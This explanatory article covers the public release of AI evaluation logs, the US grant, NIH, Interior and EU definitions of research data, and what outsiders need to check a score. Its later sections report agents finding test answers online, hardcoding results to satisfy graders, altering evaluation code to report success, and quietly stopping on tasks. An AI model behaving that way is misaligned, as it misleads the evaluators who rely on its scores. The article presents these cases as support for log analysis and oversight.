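# Public release of AI evaluation data and logs: what must be released, what may be withheld and who pays to keep it

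## What an AI evaluation produces and who may be asked to release it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence system. Evaluators choose a set of tasks, run the system on them under set conditions, and grade the results. Companies use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, governments to assess its risks, and buyers to choose between products. Most published results are single scores, such as the percentage of tasks the system completed. The questions, step-by-step records of what the system did, and grader's decisions behind these scores usually stay with whoever ran the test or are lost.

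The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to release item-level data by default wherever law and ethics permit. It notes that every test run already generates this data and that evaluators routinely throw it away once they have computed an average. A score alone also gives an outsider little to check. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that it used tools to search the records of individual runs and found cases of cheating in its own tests. A rule requiring release would have to specify which files an evaluator must hand over, and that depends on what an evaluation produces.

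### One run, from instructions to score

The simplest evaluations put a question to a model and compare the reply with an answer key. Evaluations of agents are harder to document. An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, or run.

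In τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra, an AI agent acts as a customer service representative. It chats with a customer simulated by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts everything in a run of this kind into inputs, execution and outputs.

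The inputs are whatever the agent has before it acts. In the airline test they include the policy, the tools for searching and changing bookings, and the starting state of the database. Some inputs come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and feedback during a test. The scaffold also sets the conditions for ending a run. The company that serves the model may add standing instructions. Up to three parties can therefore have written what the agent saw, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that piecing it together afterwards is not trivial.

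Execution runs in a loop. At each step the model produces some text, often with a chain of reasoning, and may call a tool. The environment (the files, databases and programs that the agent can act on) returns a result or an error message, which the model uses in the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands, and an agent may start sub-agents that work in parallel.

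The outputs are the final submission, the grader's decision and the score. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, uses a program. The agent has to fix a reported bug in real software, and a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks. Where no program can decide this, evaluators often give a second language model a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria, and have it judge the submission. Kirgis and colleagues want the judge's input, rubric and decision recorded with the submission, because erratic judges and brittle matching rules can produce a misleading score even when the behaviour is clear.

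An agent's text output may also not match the state in which it leaves the environment. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight. The grade depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Someone who has the text of the run but no record of the database cannot confirm the grade.

Evaluators run each task several times because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and they can summarise the results in different ways. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* runs succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and five runs, the plain success rate is 75%, pass@5 is 99.9% and pass^5 is about 24%. A reader who has only one of these measures, averaged over many tasks, cannot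 calculate the other two, but can estimate all three from item-level results, which record the outcome of every run on every task.

### What stays on disk afterwards

Evaluation software records much of this automatically. *Log Files*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework Inspect, lists what a log file contains. The file records whether the evaluation finished or failed, which model ran and when, the settings, the aggregate results, the amount of text the model consumed and produced, any error, and any later edits. It also records each sample's input, output, target answer and score. If someone later corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the old value stays in the file, and the editor can add a name and a reason.

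A rule that requires the release of "the logs" without defining the word could cover a few large files or several thousand small ones, with or without the grading. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole test, a "sample" is one question or problem within it, and one log file covers every sample. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes four tables that can be made from that file, with one row per evaluation, sample, message or event. Most researchers use "log" more narrowly, for the step-by-step record of one run, including what the system received, what it produced and did, and how the grader marked it. "Transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" mean roughly the same thing.

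A log's contents also depend on choices the evaluator makes before the test, so if a duty to release data is imposed afterwards, the evaluator cannot supply anything that was not recorded. By default, Inspect logs all the messages but keeps the raw exchange with the model's servers only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. A user can choose to keep all the raw exchanges or to stop storing images.

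The log is also hard to interpret without details of the test that produced it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration alongside the logs. It also advises keeping the full logs of both the tested model and any language model that graded it. The paper focuses on automated question-and-answer tests and leaves problems specific to agents to other guides, though according to the paper many of its practices also apply to agents.

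Analysing agent runs produces further records. *Transect* (2026) presents a package that uses language models to label the events in long runs, and lists what a second analyst would need to repeat the work: the source transcripts, the choice of runs, the judging settings, any custom code, the stored results and, where available, the software and model versions. The release rules in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) require that anyone be able to rebuild the summary tables from the run-level records, so that no table is the sole source for a result.

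Even people who favour release disagree about how much of this should be compulsory. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a shared format for results that requires few fields and puts prompts, model outputs and individual scores in an optional companion file. That let the project gather results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard test sets), many of which a stricter format would have shut out. But a record can satisfy the format and contain nothing about any single run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* starts instead from individual responses, with a repository of more than 10.7 million of them from 444 models. A disclosure rule also has to trade the number of models and benchmarks it covers against the detail it requires about each.

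### Who may be asked

A duty to release evaluation material can come from three sources, the first of which is public research funding. A government agency that funds a study can make release a condition of the grant. US grant rules define "research data" as the recorded factual material that researchers commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. The condition binds the institution that received the grant.

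The second source is laws on AI developers, which California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted. These laws apply to a company because of what it builds, regardless of who paid for the testing. California and Illinois put their heaviest duties on the "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

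The third is the rules of the places where results appear. A journal can require release for publication, and the operators of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, can require it for listing. Authors who dislike the rules can go elsewhere, so the rules work only to the extent that authors want to appear there.

Each source of obligation applies to a different party, so one evaluation can fall under all three or none. A private firm with modest revenue and no grant that posts a score on its own website may have no obligation to release anything. Batzner and colleagues record whether the model's developer or an independent party ran each test, because the two differ in incentives and trustworthiness. This distinction also determines who holds the files. An independent tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet can release only what the vendor's interface returned.

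Official guidance falls outside all three. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. The draft refers to voluntary adoption and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Kirgis and colleagues want the release of logs, with gated access where necessary, to become the default expectation whenever a company launches a model. This is a proposed norm, so a developer who ignored it would break no rule.

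### Four levels of openness

Release is a matter of degree, and four levels cover most of the possibilities.

At the first level, anyone can download the material without asking. Kirgis and colleagues name SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench as prominent agent leaderboards that have begun to publish logs along with scores.

Access at the second level is gated, so people must apply, pass vetting and accept limits on what they may do with the files. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's ministry for innovation, science and economic development (ISED), raises this option for test sets with hazardous content, which evaluators might share with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need to know.

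At the third level, only a regulator or an auditor sees the material. A law or a contract names the recipient, and unlike with gated access, no one else can apply. The public learns at most what the recipient concludes.

At the fourth level, the evaluator keeps the material but does not show it to outsiders. A rule at this level sets a retention period, which is how long the evaluator must store the files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks only for this when it says that evaluators should retain full logs. Test questions can also be kept this way. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST programme, AITE, tests models on unseen data.

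ISED divides audiences into the public, trusted actors (such as governments and oversight bodies), and the developers of the tested system. Trusted actors span the second and third levels. Developers matter as a separate group when an outsider runs the test and finds a weakness that only the developer can repair. Sending the developer the details is then a form of gated access with one recipient.

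The levels apply to individual files, so one evaluation can use all four, with public scores, gated transcripts and a few tasks that only an auditor reads. An evaluator can also redact a document, which means removing part of it before publication, so that the rest can move to a more open level. Publishing a file and deleting one are both hard to undo. Once test questions are on the open web, they may end up in developers' training data, a problem known as contamination.

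### An invented example

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An evaluation has 200 agent tasks. Evaluators run each task 5 times on each of 3 models, which produces 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 transcripts of about 2 MB each. Each task also needs about 1 GB of environment files, which are the software, databases and documents that the agent works with. Twenty tasks contain details of software attacks, and fifteen others use material licensed from third parties. Twelve people also attempted tasks to provide human baselines, which are scores that readers can compare with the models' scores. The records of these attempts are in addition to the 3,000 transcripts.

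| Group of tasks | Tasks | Transcripts | Size of transcripts | Environment files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack details | 20 | 300 | 0.6 GB | 20 GB |
| Licensed third-party material | 15 | 225 | 0.45 GB | 15 GB |
| Neither | 165 | 2,475 | 4.95 GB | 165 GB |
| All | 200 | 3,000 | 6 GB | 200 GB |

The environment files are about 33 times the size of the transcripts, so a rule that covers only transcripts applies to roughly 3% of the bytes. More than four-fifths of the tasks raise neither the attack problem nor the licence problem.

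The 2 MB figure is the least certain of the assumptions. UK AISI says that Inspect's compact file format typically takes an eighth of the space of plain text. If the 2 MB refers to compact files, the same 3,000 transcripts would fill about 48 GB as plain text. Long runs widen the range further, because an agent's model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, and a log that stores each call in full repeats the early messages. If each step adds one message, a 100-step run stores 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages instead of 100. UK AISI reports that removing such duplicates and compressing the files better reduces storage tenfold for typical agent tests.

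A university group with a US federal grant and a large frontier developer both run this test, with the same tasks, file sizes and twelve volunteers. The university group tests three models from other companies, and the developer tests three of its own. The university group must follow its funder's rules and has only the data that the vendors' interfaces returned. The developer is subject to the AI laws and has all the data, including whatever its own servers recorded during the runs. If either submits the results to a journal or leaderboard, that venue's conditions also apply.

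## How open-data rules define the data that must be released

The university group in the example comes under the rules for publicly funded research. The main US rule has defined research data since 1999, and the definition grew out of a dispute about air pollution. Several later definitions share its wording.

### From "all data" to the data behind a regulation

In the late 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was tightening its limits on ozone and airborne particles. Part of the evidence came from Harvard's Six Cities study, which linked particle pollution to health and was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Industry groups asked for the underlying data, but the researchers refused, citing confidentiality agreements with their subjects.

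The groups could not get the data from the government either, which the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* traces to the Supreme Court's decision in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but the Court held that a grantee's data are agency records only if an agency has created or obtained them. An agency's right to ask for the data is not enough.

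In October 1998 Congress added a short provision, now known as the Shelby Amendment after its sponsor, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, to a large spending bill without first holding hearings on it. The text, which appears in the National Research Council's *Access to Research Data in the 21st Century* (2002), required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to change the grant rules so that the public could obtain "all data produced under an award" through FOIA procedures. Applied literally to the university group, that would include every transcript, every abandoned script and the records of all twelve volunteers.

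Supporters wanted the public to be able to check the science behind expensive regulations. Scientists feared that companies and rivals would use requests to get intellectual property or harass researchers, and that people would stop volunteering for studies. OMB received over 9,000 comments on its first proposal and revised it twice before issuing a final version in autumn 1999.

That version was far narrower than the amendment. OMB replaced "all data" with a definition of research data. It limited the duty to data behind published findings that the government had used in developing a legally binding action, and applied it only to new and continuing awards. It considered a further limit, to actions with an economic impact of $100 million or more, but dropped it. The US Chamber of Commerce disagreed with OMB's reading and said it would sue. Shelby called the result narrow but "a good first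 step".

Whether the rule applied also depended on who funded the study. According to the National Research Council, a project with even a small share of federal money had to produce all its data, while a privately funded study fell outside the rule even if an agency based a legal ruling on it. In the example, a small federal contribution would mean the rule covered all 3,000 of the university group's transcripts. The large frontier developer has no grant, so the public would have no right under this rule to see its logs, even if a regulator relied on its test.

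Few people have used the rule. By the time of the workshop described in the National Research Council's report, NIH had received seven requests, granted four and denied three. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that requesters used the provision often, and suggested that the hoped-for benefits and feared harms had mostly not appeared. The many preconditions probably explain some of the low use. The Congressional Research Service also noted that agencies were separately making more research results public, which made FOIA requests less necessary.

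### The current wording

The rule is now paragraph (e) of 2 CFR 200.315, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property* section. Research data are "recorded factual material" that is "commonly accepted in the scientific community as necessary to validate research findings". Each part of this definition narrows the category:

- "Recorded" limits it to what the grantee actually saved.
- "Factual" separates records from opinions and arguments.
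- "Commonly accepted in the scientific community" makes the habits of the field the standard, so neither the grantee nor the agency can simply choose.
- "Necessary to validate" leaves out material that would be helpful but that a checker could do without.

The paragraph then excludes from research data drafts of papers, preliminary analyses, peer reviews, plans for future research, communications with colleagues, and physical objects such as laboratory samples. It also excludes trade secrets and personal information. For a software test, excluding physical objects hardly matters, but excluding preliminary analyses could matter a great deal.

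Meeting the definition does not by itself oblige anyone to release anything. Three further conditions must hold:

1. The findings are published. They count as published if they appeared in a peer-reviewed scientific or technical journal, or if a federal agency publicly cited them in developing an action with the force and effect of law.
2. The federal government used the findings in developing such an action.
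3. The agency asks the grantee for the data in response to a FOIA request.

Journal publication alone therefore does not trigger paragraph (e). If the university group publishes its agent test in a journal and no agency uses it, the group has no duty under that paragraph to release the logs, however many people ask for them. If an agency later relies on the article in a binding regulation, someone can file a FOIA request, the agency can ask the group for the data, and the group must supply them. That could happen years after publication, when the group may no longer have the files.

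The wording has also loosened for agencies. Under the 1999 text, the agency "shall request" the data and the grantee would provide them within a reasonable time. The current paragraph requires the grantee to provide the data if the agency asks, but it does not require the agency to ask and sets no time limit.

Two neighbouring paragraphs apply without a FOIA request. Under paragraph (d), the government may obtain and publish the data produced under an award, even if no findings have been published. An agency could use this power to collect the logs of every evaluation it funds, but it is not required to. Paragraph (f) encourages agencies to work with grantees on public access and states that FOIA may not be the best way to provide it.

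### How other definitions differ

NIH has changed its definition of research data. Its earlier data-sharing guidance defined them as the material "necessary to document, support, and validate" findings, and the policy applied to applicants who requested $500,000 or more in direct costs in any year. The current policy took effect on 25 January 2023, according to NIH's *Scientific Data Sharing*. It defines data as material "of sufficient quality to validate and replicate research findings", whether or not anyone uses it to support a scholarly publication, as quoted in *What is considered "scientific data"* (Goldman, 2022) on a Harvard Medical School library site.

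The grant rule covers material that a checker needs, while NIH's definition covers material that is good enough for checking. A sound dataset can therefore be scientific data under NIH's definition even if nobody needs it to check a paper. NIH's definition also adds "replicate". A checker can validate a success rate by recounting the passes and failures in the logs, but replicating it requires running the tasks again.

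The third difference is that NIH's definition covers unpublished data. According to *NIH Releases Final Rule on Data Sharing Requirement*, by the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, NIH's draft applied only to data that supported research findings or scholarly publications. Arnold Ventures objected in its comments that journals are reluctant to publish null results, so data that other scholars could use would go unused. NIH's final wording met this objection.

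NIH excludes everything the grant rule does, plus laboratory notebooks and completed case report forms, on which clinical researchers record information about each participant.

This broader definition comes with a weaker duty to share. *NIH Releases Final Data Management and Sharing Policy*, from the American Society of Plant Biologists, notes that the policy does not explicitly require researchers to share all scientific data. They must submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and NIH hopes that planning will make sharing routine.

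The European Union's Open Data Directive of 2019 defines research data as digital documents, other than scientific publications, that people collect or produce during research and that meet either of two tests. Either researchers use them "as evidence in the research process", or the research community commonly accepts them as necessary to validate findings and results. The second test is close to the US grant rule, but the first does not depend on what the field usually expects. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the term "document" is not meant to cover computer programs. The recitals' examples of research data include experimental results, survey results and interview recordings. In the US, the National Research Council reported that OMB had left the status of interview tapes open.

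The directive places its main duty on member states, which must adopt policies that aim to make publicly funded research data openly available by default. The right to reuse research data applies only where researchers or their institutions have already made the data public through a repository. The directive alone therefore does not require a research group to upload a transcript.

The US Department of the Interior has the widest definition. Its supplementary grant rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the requirements for availability of data?*, covers data, methodology, factual inputs, models, analyses, technical information, reports and conclusions that result from a grant. The rule is not limited to published findings and does not exempt preliminary analyses. The material must be available in a way that is "sufficient for independent verification".

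However, the rule makes all this available to the Department, and the public does not automatically see any of it. Under *Forsham*, the Department's right to request the material would not make it an agency record, though files the Department actually collected could become agency records. Interior's rule is a good example of broad wording, but in practice it mostly provides the third level of openness, where only an official body sees the material.

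Other federal agencies have converged on a definition close to the grant rule's. *Core Elements of Federal Public Access Policies* tabulates the data policies of 17 agencies and agency divisions as of April 2026. It was made by SPARC, a coalition that campaigns for open access to research, with the university network HELIOS Open. It summarises the usual definition as digital recorded factual material used to validate research. The exclusions also resemble the grant rule's, though some policies exclude laboratory notebooks, peer reviews or case reports and others do not mention them.

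The deadlines vary more. Depending on the agency, researchers must share data underlying a publication by the date the article appears, within 30 days of it, or as soon as practicable afterwards. For other data, some policies set the deadline at the end of the award. Another deadline in the table is the completion of the final study or five years after the award closes, whichever comes first. Some policies specify only timely sharing, and some set no date.

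### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Fourteen of the 17 agency policies in SPARC's table took effect in 2025 or 2026. In August 2022 the White House science office issued guidance that, as the University of Illinois Library summarises it, called for researchers to release the data underlying an article when it is published. Agencies had until 31 December 2025 to put their plans into effect, according to NC State University Libraries' *Meeting New Federal Agency Public Access Requirements For Research Publications and Data*. SPARC also lists the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science", of 23 May 2025, among the White House guidance behind the policies.

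The latest policy in the table is the Department of Agriculture's, which covers new and existing awards from 7 April 2026, according to Stanford Libraries' *Federal public access policies*. NIH kept its 2023 policy but requires a new format for data plans in applications due from 25 May 2026.

Harvard University's *Federal Public Access Policy Sessions* (2026), which advertises training for researchers, states that federally funded publications and data must now be immediately available. This fairly summarizes the general aim, but SPARC's table shows that some agencies give researchers longer, especially for data that do not support an article.

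The government-wide definition has not changed, but the rules around it may. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a rewrite of 2 CFR part 200 that OMB and 41 other agencies proposed on 29 May 2026. The amendments in the text OMB (2026) published skip from section 200.313 to section 200.318, so the research data rule in section 200.315 would not change. Interior's broader data rule would also stay the same. Another proposed change would confirm that grantees may keep confidential business information from the public.

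Congress has meanwhile barred OMB from finalising the proposal, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026, in a temporary funding law signed in September (The Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026). In November the American Institute of Biological Sciences urged scientists to write to Congress in support of extending the block (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). On 3 December the block was still due to end on the 11th, and OMB had sent Congress its requests for another temporary funding law, to run until 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). The definition of research data would stay the same whether or not the block continues, because the proposal as drafted does not change it.

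### Applying the definitions to the university group

Suppose the university group publishes a journal article about the three models it tested. It also has two sets of files that the article does not use: 200 transcripts from a fourth model, which attempted each task once, and 100 sets of notes from an early version of its model grader, which the group abandoned after finding mistakes.

The table applies each definition as if it governed the group's work, assuming that a regulator has used the article and that someone has filed a FOIA request. It does not cover confidentiality or deadlines. None of the definitions mentions AI evaluations, so the entries are interpretations of the wording.

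| Material | US grant rule | NIH policy | Interior rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and scores behind the article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model grader's notes behind those scores | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Databases and documents in the environment files | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold code | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Transcripts of the unreported fourth model | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
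| Notes from the abandoned grader | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

Even the first row could be challenged under the grant rule, which covers only data that the field commonly accepts as necessary. Evaluators often discard item-level results, so a group that wanted to keep its transcripts private could argue that its field has never treated them as necessary. That argument is weak for the outcomes of individual runs, since nobody can check a success rate without them, but stronger for full transcripts, at least where a program did the grading. The EU's wording mostly avoids this problem because it covers data used as evidence, and the group used its transcripts that way regardless of what other evaluators do.

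It is harder to tell whether the scaffold counts as data. A checker rerunning the test needs it, but it is a tool, and the US definitions cover factual records. NIH has separately sought comments on sharing research software, which suggests that it does not think its data policy settles the matter. Interior's terms "methodology" and "technical information", though, are broad enough to include the code.

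### Failed runs

The 3,000 transcripts include runs in which the agent fails its task. Those runs are also results, so the group cannot leave them out just because the agent failed.

The rules are less clear about runs that crash. Suppose a group runs a model 1,000 times, and 60 runs stop because the vendor's server fails. The other 940 produce 500 successes. The group repeats the 60 crashed runs, gets 30 more successes and reports 530 out of 1,000, or 53%. If it had counted the crashes as failures, the score would have been 50%. Someone who receives only the final 1,000 transcripts cannot tell that the group replaced the crashed runs.

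The grant rule covers a record of the crashed runs, because the runs relate to a published finding and the record is necessary to validate it. Under NIH's definition, the group could object that a half-finished transcript is not "of sufficient quality". That may be true, but a list of which runs crashed and which ones the group repeated would easily meet that standard.

The article reports no finding about the fourth model, so the grant rule does not cover its 200 transcripts. NIH's definition does cover them, for the reason Arnold Ventures gave about null results. If the fourth model did badly and the group lost interest, those transcripts may be the only record of its performance. Even so, the group's duty under the NIH policy would depend on its data plan, which might give a reason for not sharing them.

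### Whether a grader's notes are preliminary analyses

When a language model grades a submission, it usually writes an explanation along with its mark. The group could argue that these explanations are preliminary analyses, because they are judgements made in reaching a result, or that they are opinions and not factual material.

The notes behind the reported scores are better read as data. The exclusions list preliminary analyses alongside drafts, research plans and messages between colleagues, all of which come from researchers still working out what they think. The grader's mark is not provisional in that way, because the group added it into the published score. It is also a fact that the grader gave that mark and explanation, even if the explanation is wrong. A checker needs both to find grading errors.

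The abandoned grader's notes fit the exclusion much better, because the group rejected the method and reported nothing from it. Labels that analysts later add to transcripts look preliminary while the group is exploring, but become data once the group publishes a figure based on them.

Because communications are excluded, an email in which two members of the group agree to drop a faulty task is not research data, even though it may be the only record of their reason. A funder that wants the reason has to require the group to record it in a file that counts as research data.

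Under the US rule, the group would be the first to decide all these questions. The National Research Council noted that OMB left researchers some discretion over which materials to hand over, and that it set out no process for resolving their disagreements with the institution, the agency or the requester.

### Preprints and blog posts

Much AI research first appears as a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) or a blog post. Neither is a peer-reviewed journal article, so under the grant rule the findings would count as published only if an agency publicly cited them in developing a binding action. A citation in voluntary guidance, such as NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, would not be enough. Conference papers are less clear, because the leading machine learning conferences use peer review but the rule refers to journals. An agency might accept conference proceedings as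 a technical journal, but a group could reasonably dispute that.

The choice of venue does not affect the NIH and Interior definitions or whether the files are research data under the EU directive. However, the right to reuse the files under the directive still depends on whether someone has deposited them in a repository.

Under the newer agency policies, where the group publishes its results can affect when it must release its data. The deadline for data underlying an article runs from the article's publication. If the group never writes an article, its logs may fall under the looser terms for other data. Suppose the group posts its results on a blog six months into a three-year award, and its funder requires other data by the end of the award. The group could then wait another 30 months to release the logs, and by then the vendors may well have replaced all three models.

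## What an outsider needs in order to check an evaluation result

Under the US grant rule, each field decides which records are "necessary to validate research findings", and AI evaluators have not agreed on which records those are. One way to decide is to ask which errors an outsider could detect with a given set of files. Suppose the university group reports that a model succeeded in 53% of its runs. An outsider might have that average alone, the item-level results behind it, the full transcripts, or the transcripts together with the environment files and the grader.

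What an outsider needs also depends on what the group claims. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the person making it has fixed four things: the policy the agent must meet, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so by this standard it cannot be checked. An outsider needs fewer files to check that "the model passed 53% of 1,000 runs of this test" than to check that "the model can handle customer complaints", because the first claim is narrower.

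### The average score

Someone who has only the average can check little more than whether the score is arithmetically possible. The group ran 200 tasks five times each, so each run is worth 0.1 percentage points and a score of 53.27% would have to be a mistake. A score of 53.2% is possible, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether it is correct.

Comparing published averages is not much help either. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test, MMLU, because the testing software differed. They also report perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for another model on the same text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both calculations started from the same total error, but one divided it by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the other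 by the number of words.

An average also loses the spread of successes across tasks. Calculating pass^*k* as *p*^*k* requires a task's true success rate *p*, but in practice evaluators have only counts. Kirgis and colleagues use this estimate:

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*ᵢ, *k*)

*T* is the number of tasks, and Σ adds one term for each task *i* from 1 to *T*. The evaluators ran task *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times, and *c*ᵢ of those runs succeeded. *k* is the number of runs that must all succeed. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Each term is therefore the share of all groups of *k* runs of task *i* in which every run succeeded.

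Suppose a model attempts two tasks five times each. Its average pass rate is 80% if it passes each task four times, and also if it passes one task five times and the other three times. But pass^5, which estimates the chance of passing a task on all five attempts, differs between the two cases. It is 0 in the first, because both terms are C(4, 5) / C(5, 5) = 0, and 50% in the second, because the terms are 1 and 0. A company that needs a job done correctly every time would care about that difference, which the average doesn't show.

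With five runs per task, each term is either 0 or 1, so the estimate for any single task is rough. A task with a true success rate of 80% would succeed five times in a row about 33% of the time, but a record of 4 out of 5 gives a term of 0. These errors cancel out on average, and more runs allow values between 0 and 1. For example, 8 successes in 10 runs give 56/252, or 22%. An outsider needs *c*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ for every task to calculate these terms.

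Pooling unlike data causes similar trouble. Zhao describes a rerun of CatchBench, a test from the same research group. One part of the test rates methods for spotting agents whose settings give them more privileges than their task needs, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654 over 1,187 configurations from six sources, but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On the source where it scored 0.961, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so a high score there is poor evidence that a method can spot excess privileges.

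### Item-level results

An outsider who has the outcome of every run on every task can recalculate the average and pass^*k*, check whether any tasks are missing, and find tasks that every model fails.

They can also compare models more sharply. ISED wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If a second model answers 87 correctly, the intervals overlap and there may be no real difference. Item-level results allow a better test, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose the second model answers 91 correctly. Its interval, 84% to 95%, still overlaps with the first. Whether the gap could be luck depends on which questions each model got right:

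- The second model might answer everything the first one did, plus eight more questions. The models then differ on eight questions and the second wins all of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time.
- The second model might win 17 questions that the first one missed, and miss 9 that the first one got right. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

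The two averages are the same in both cases.

Results from many models can also expose faulty questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses the results of 66 models on 567 MMLU questions to measure how closely success on each question correlated with a model's total on all the others. Stronger models should do better on a good question, and one question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, so models that did well on the rest of the test were no more likely, or were less likely, to answer them correctly. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key could cause that.

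The same researchers looked at a test of basic deduction, in which a model reads statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and works out what a particular wolf fears. The questions fell into three clusters, largely according to their correct answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" were in one cluster, and all those with the answer "sheep" were in another. Some of the difference between models may come from a tendency to name certain animals, which nobody would have suspected from average scores alone.

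Batzner and colleagues checked HELM, Stanford's public archive of language model results, by rerunning three models on 14 of its tests and comparing the scores with HELM's item-level records. On one test, the official run and the rerun had used different questions despite following the same recipe, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official records for one family of models contained empty replies, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real but mostly wrong ones. The researchers could not explain some smaller disagreements.

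In a simple question-and-answer test, the question, reply and grade are nearly the whole record, so releasing them is almost the same as releasing the transcript. Item-level results leave out much more of an agent's record. If an agent fails a task in all five runs, an outsider cannot tell from these results whether it lacked the skill or the browser crashed each time.

### Full transcripts

The largest public demonstration of what transcripts add is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 tests covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team published all the logs. They then studied 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests with Docent, which uses a language model to find behaviour the user describes, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

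Some agents passed tests without solving the tasks as intended. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research test, an agent found the test's answers online. On two science tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to satisfy the grader.

Some failures were misleading too. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. In AssistantBench, the test instructions called for a blank answer if agents could not find the information, while the scaffold instructions called for an answer and a separate field marked false. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

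The official code for τ-Bench, a customer service test, came with a scaffold that included worked examples for the agent to imitate, and some of these were real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues learned this from the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis. They also point out that a web agent that declines to answer gets the same score of zero as one that leaks the user's credit card details.

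Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs, compared their findings with reports from safety organisations, and collected more cases of inflated scores. On SWE-bench, agents could find the later fix in a project's version history. In hacking exercises, agents found published solutions containing the exact answer. The evaluation group METR has documented agents altering the evaluation code so that it reported success.

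Evaluation scores can also be too low. The research group Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the default scaffold lacked. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated some models' hacking ability because the models refused tasks or quietly stopped trying, and the grader counted both as failures.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study from March 2026, which found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some fixes were hard to read or broke the project's conventions. This weakens any claim that the agent can do a programmer's job, though it doesn't make the pass rate wrong. An outsider needs the submitted code to find such problems.

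### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, with 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write a rubric for telling a faulty task from a real failure. Two language models, given the answer key, applied the rubric to the transcripts, and the researchers then checked each task themselves.

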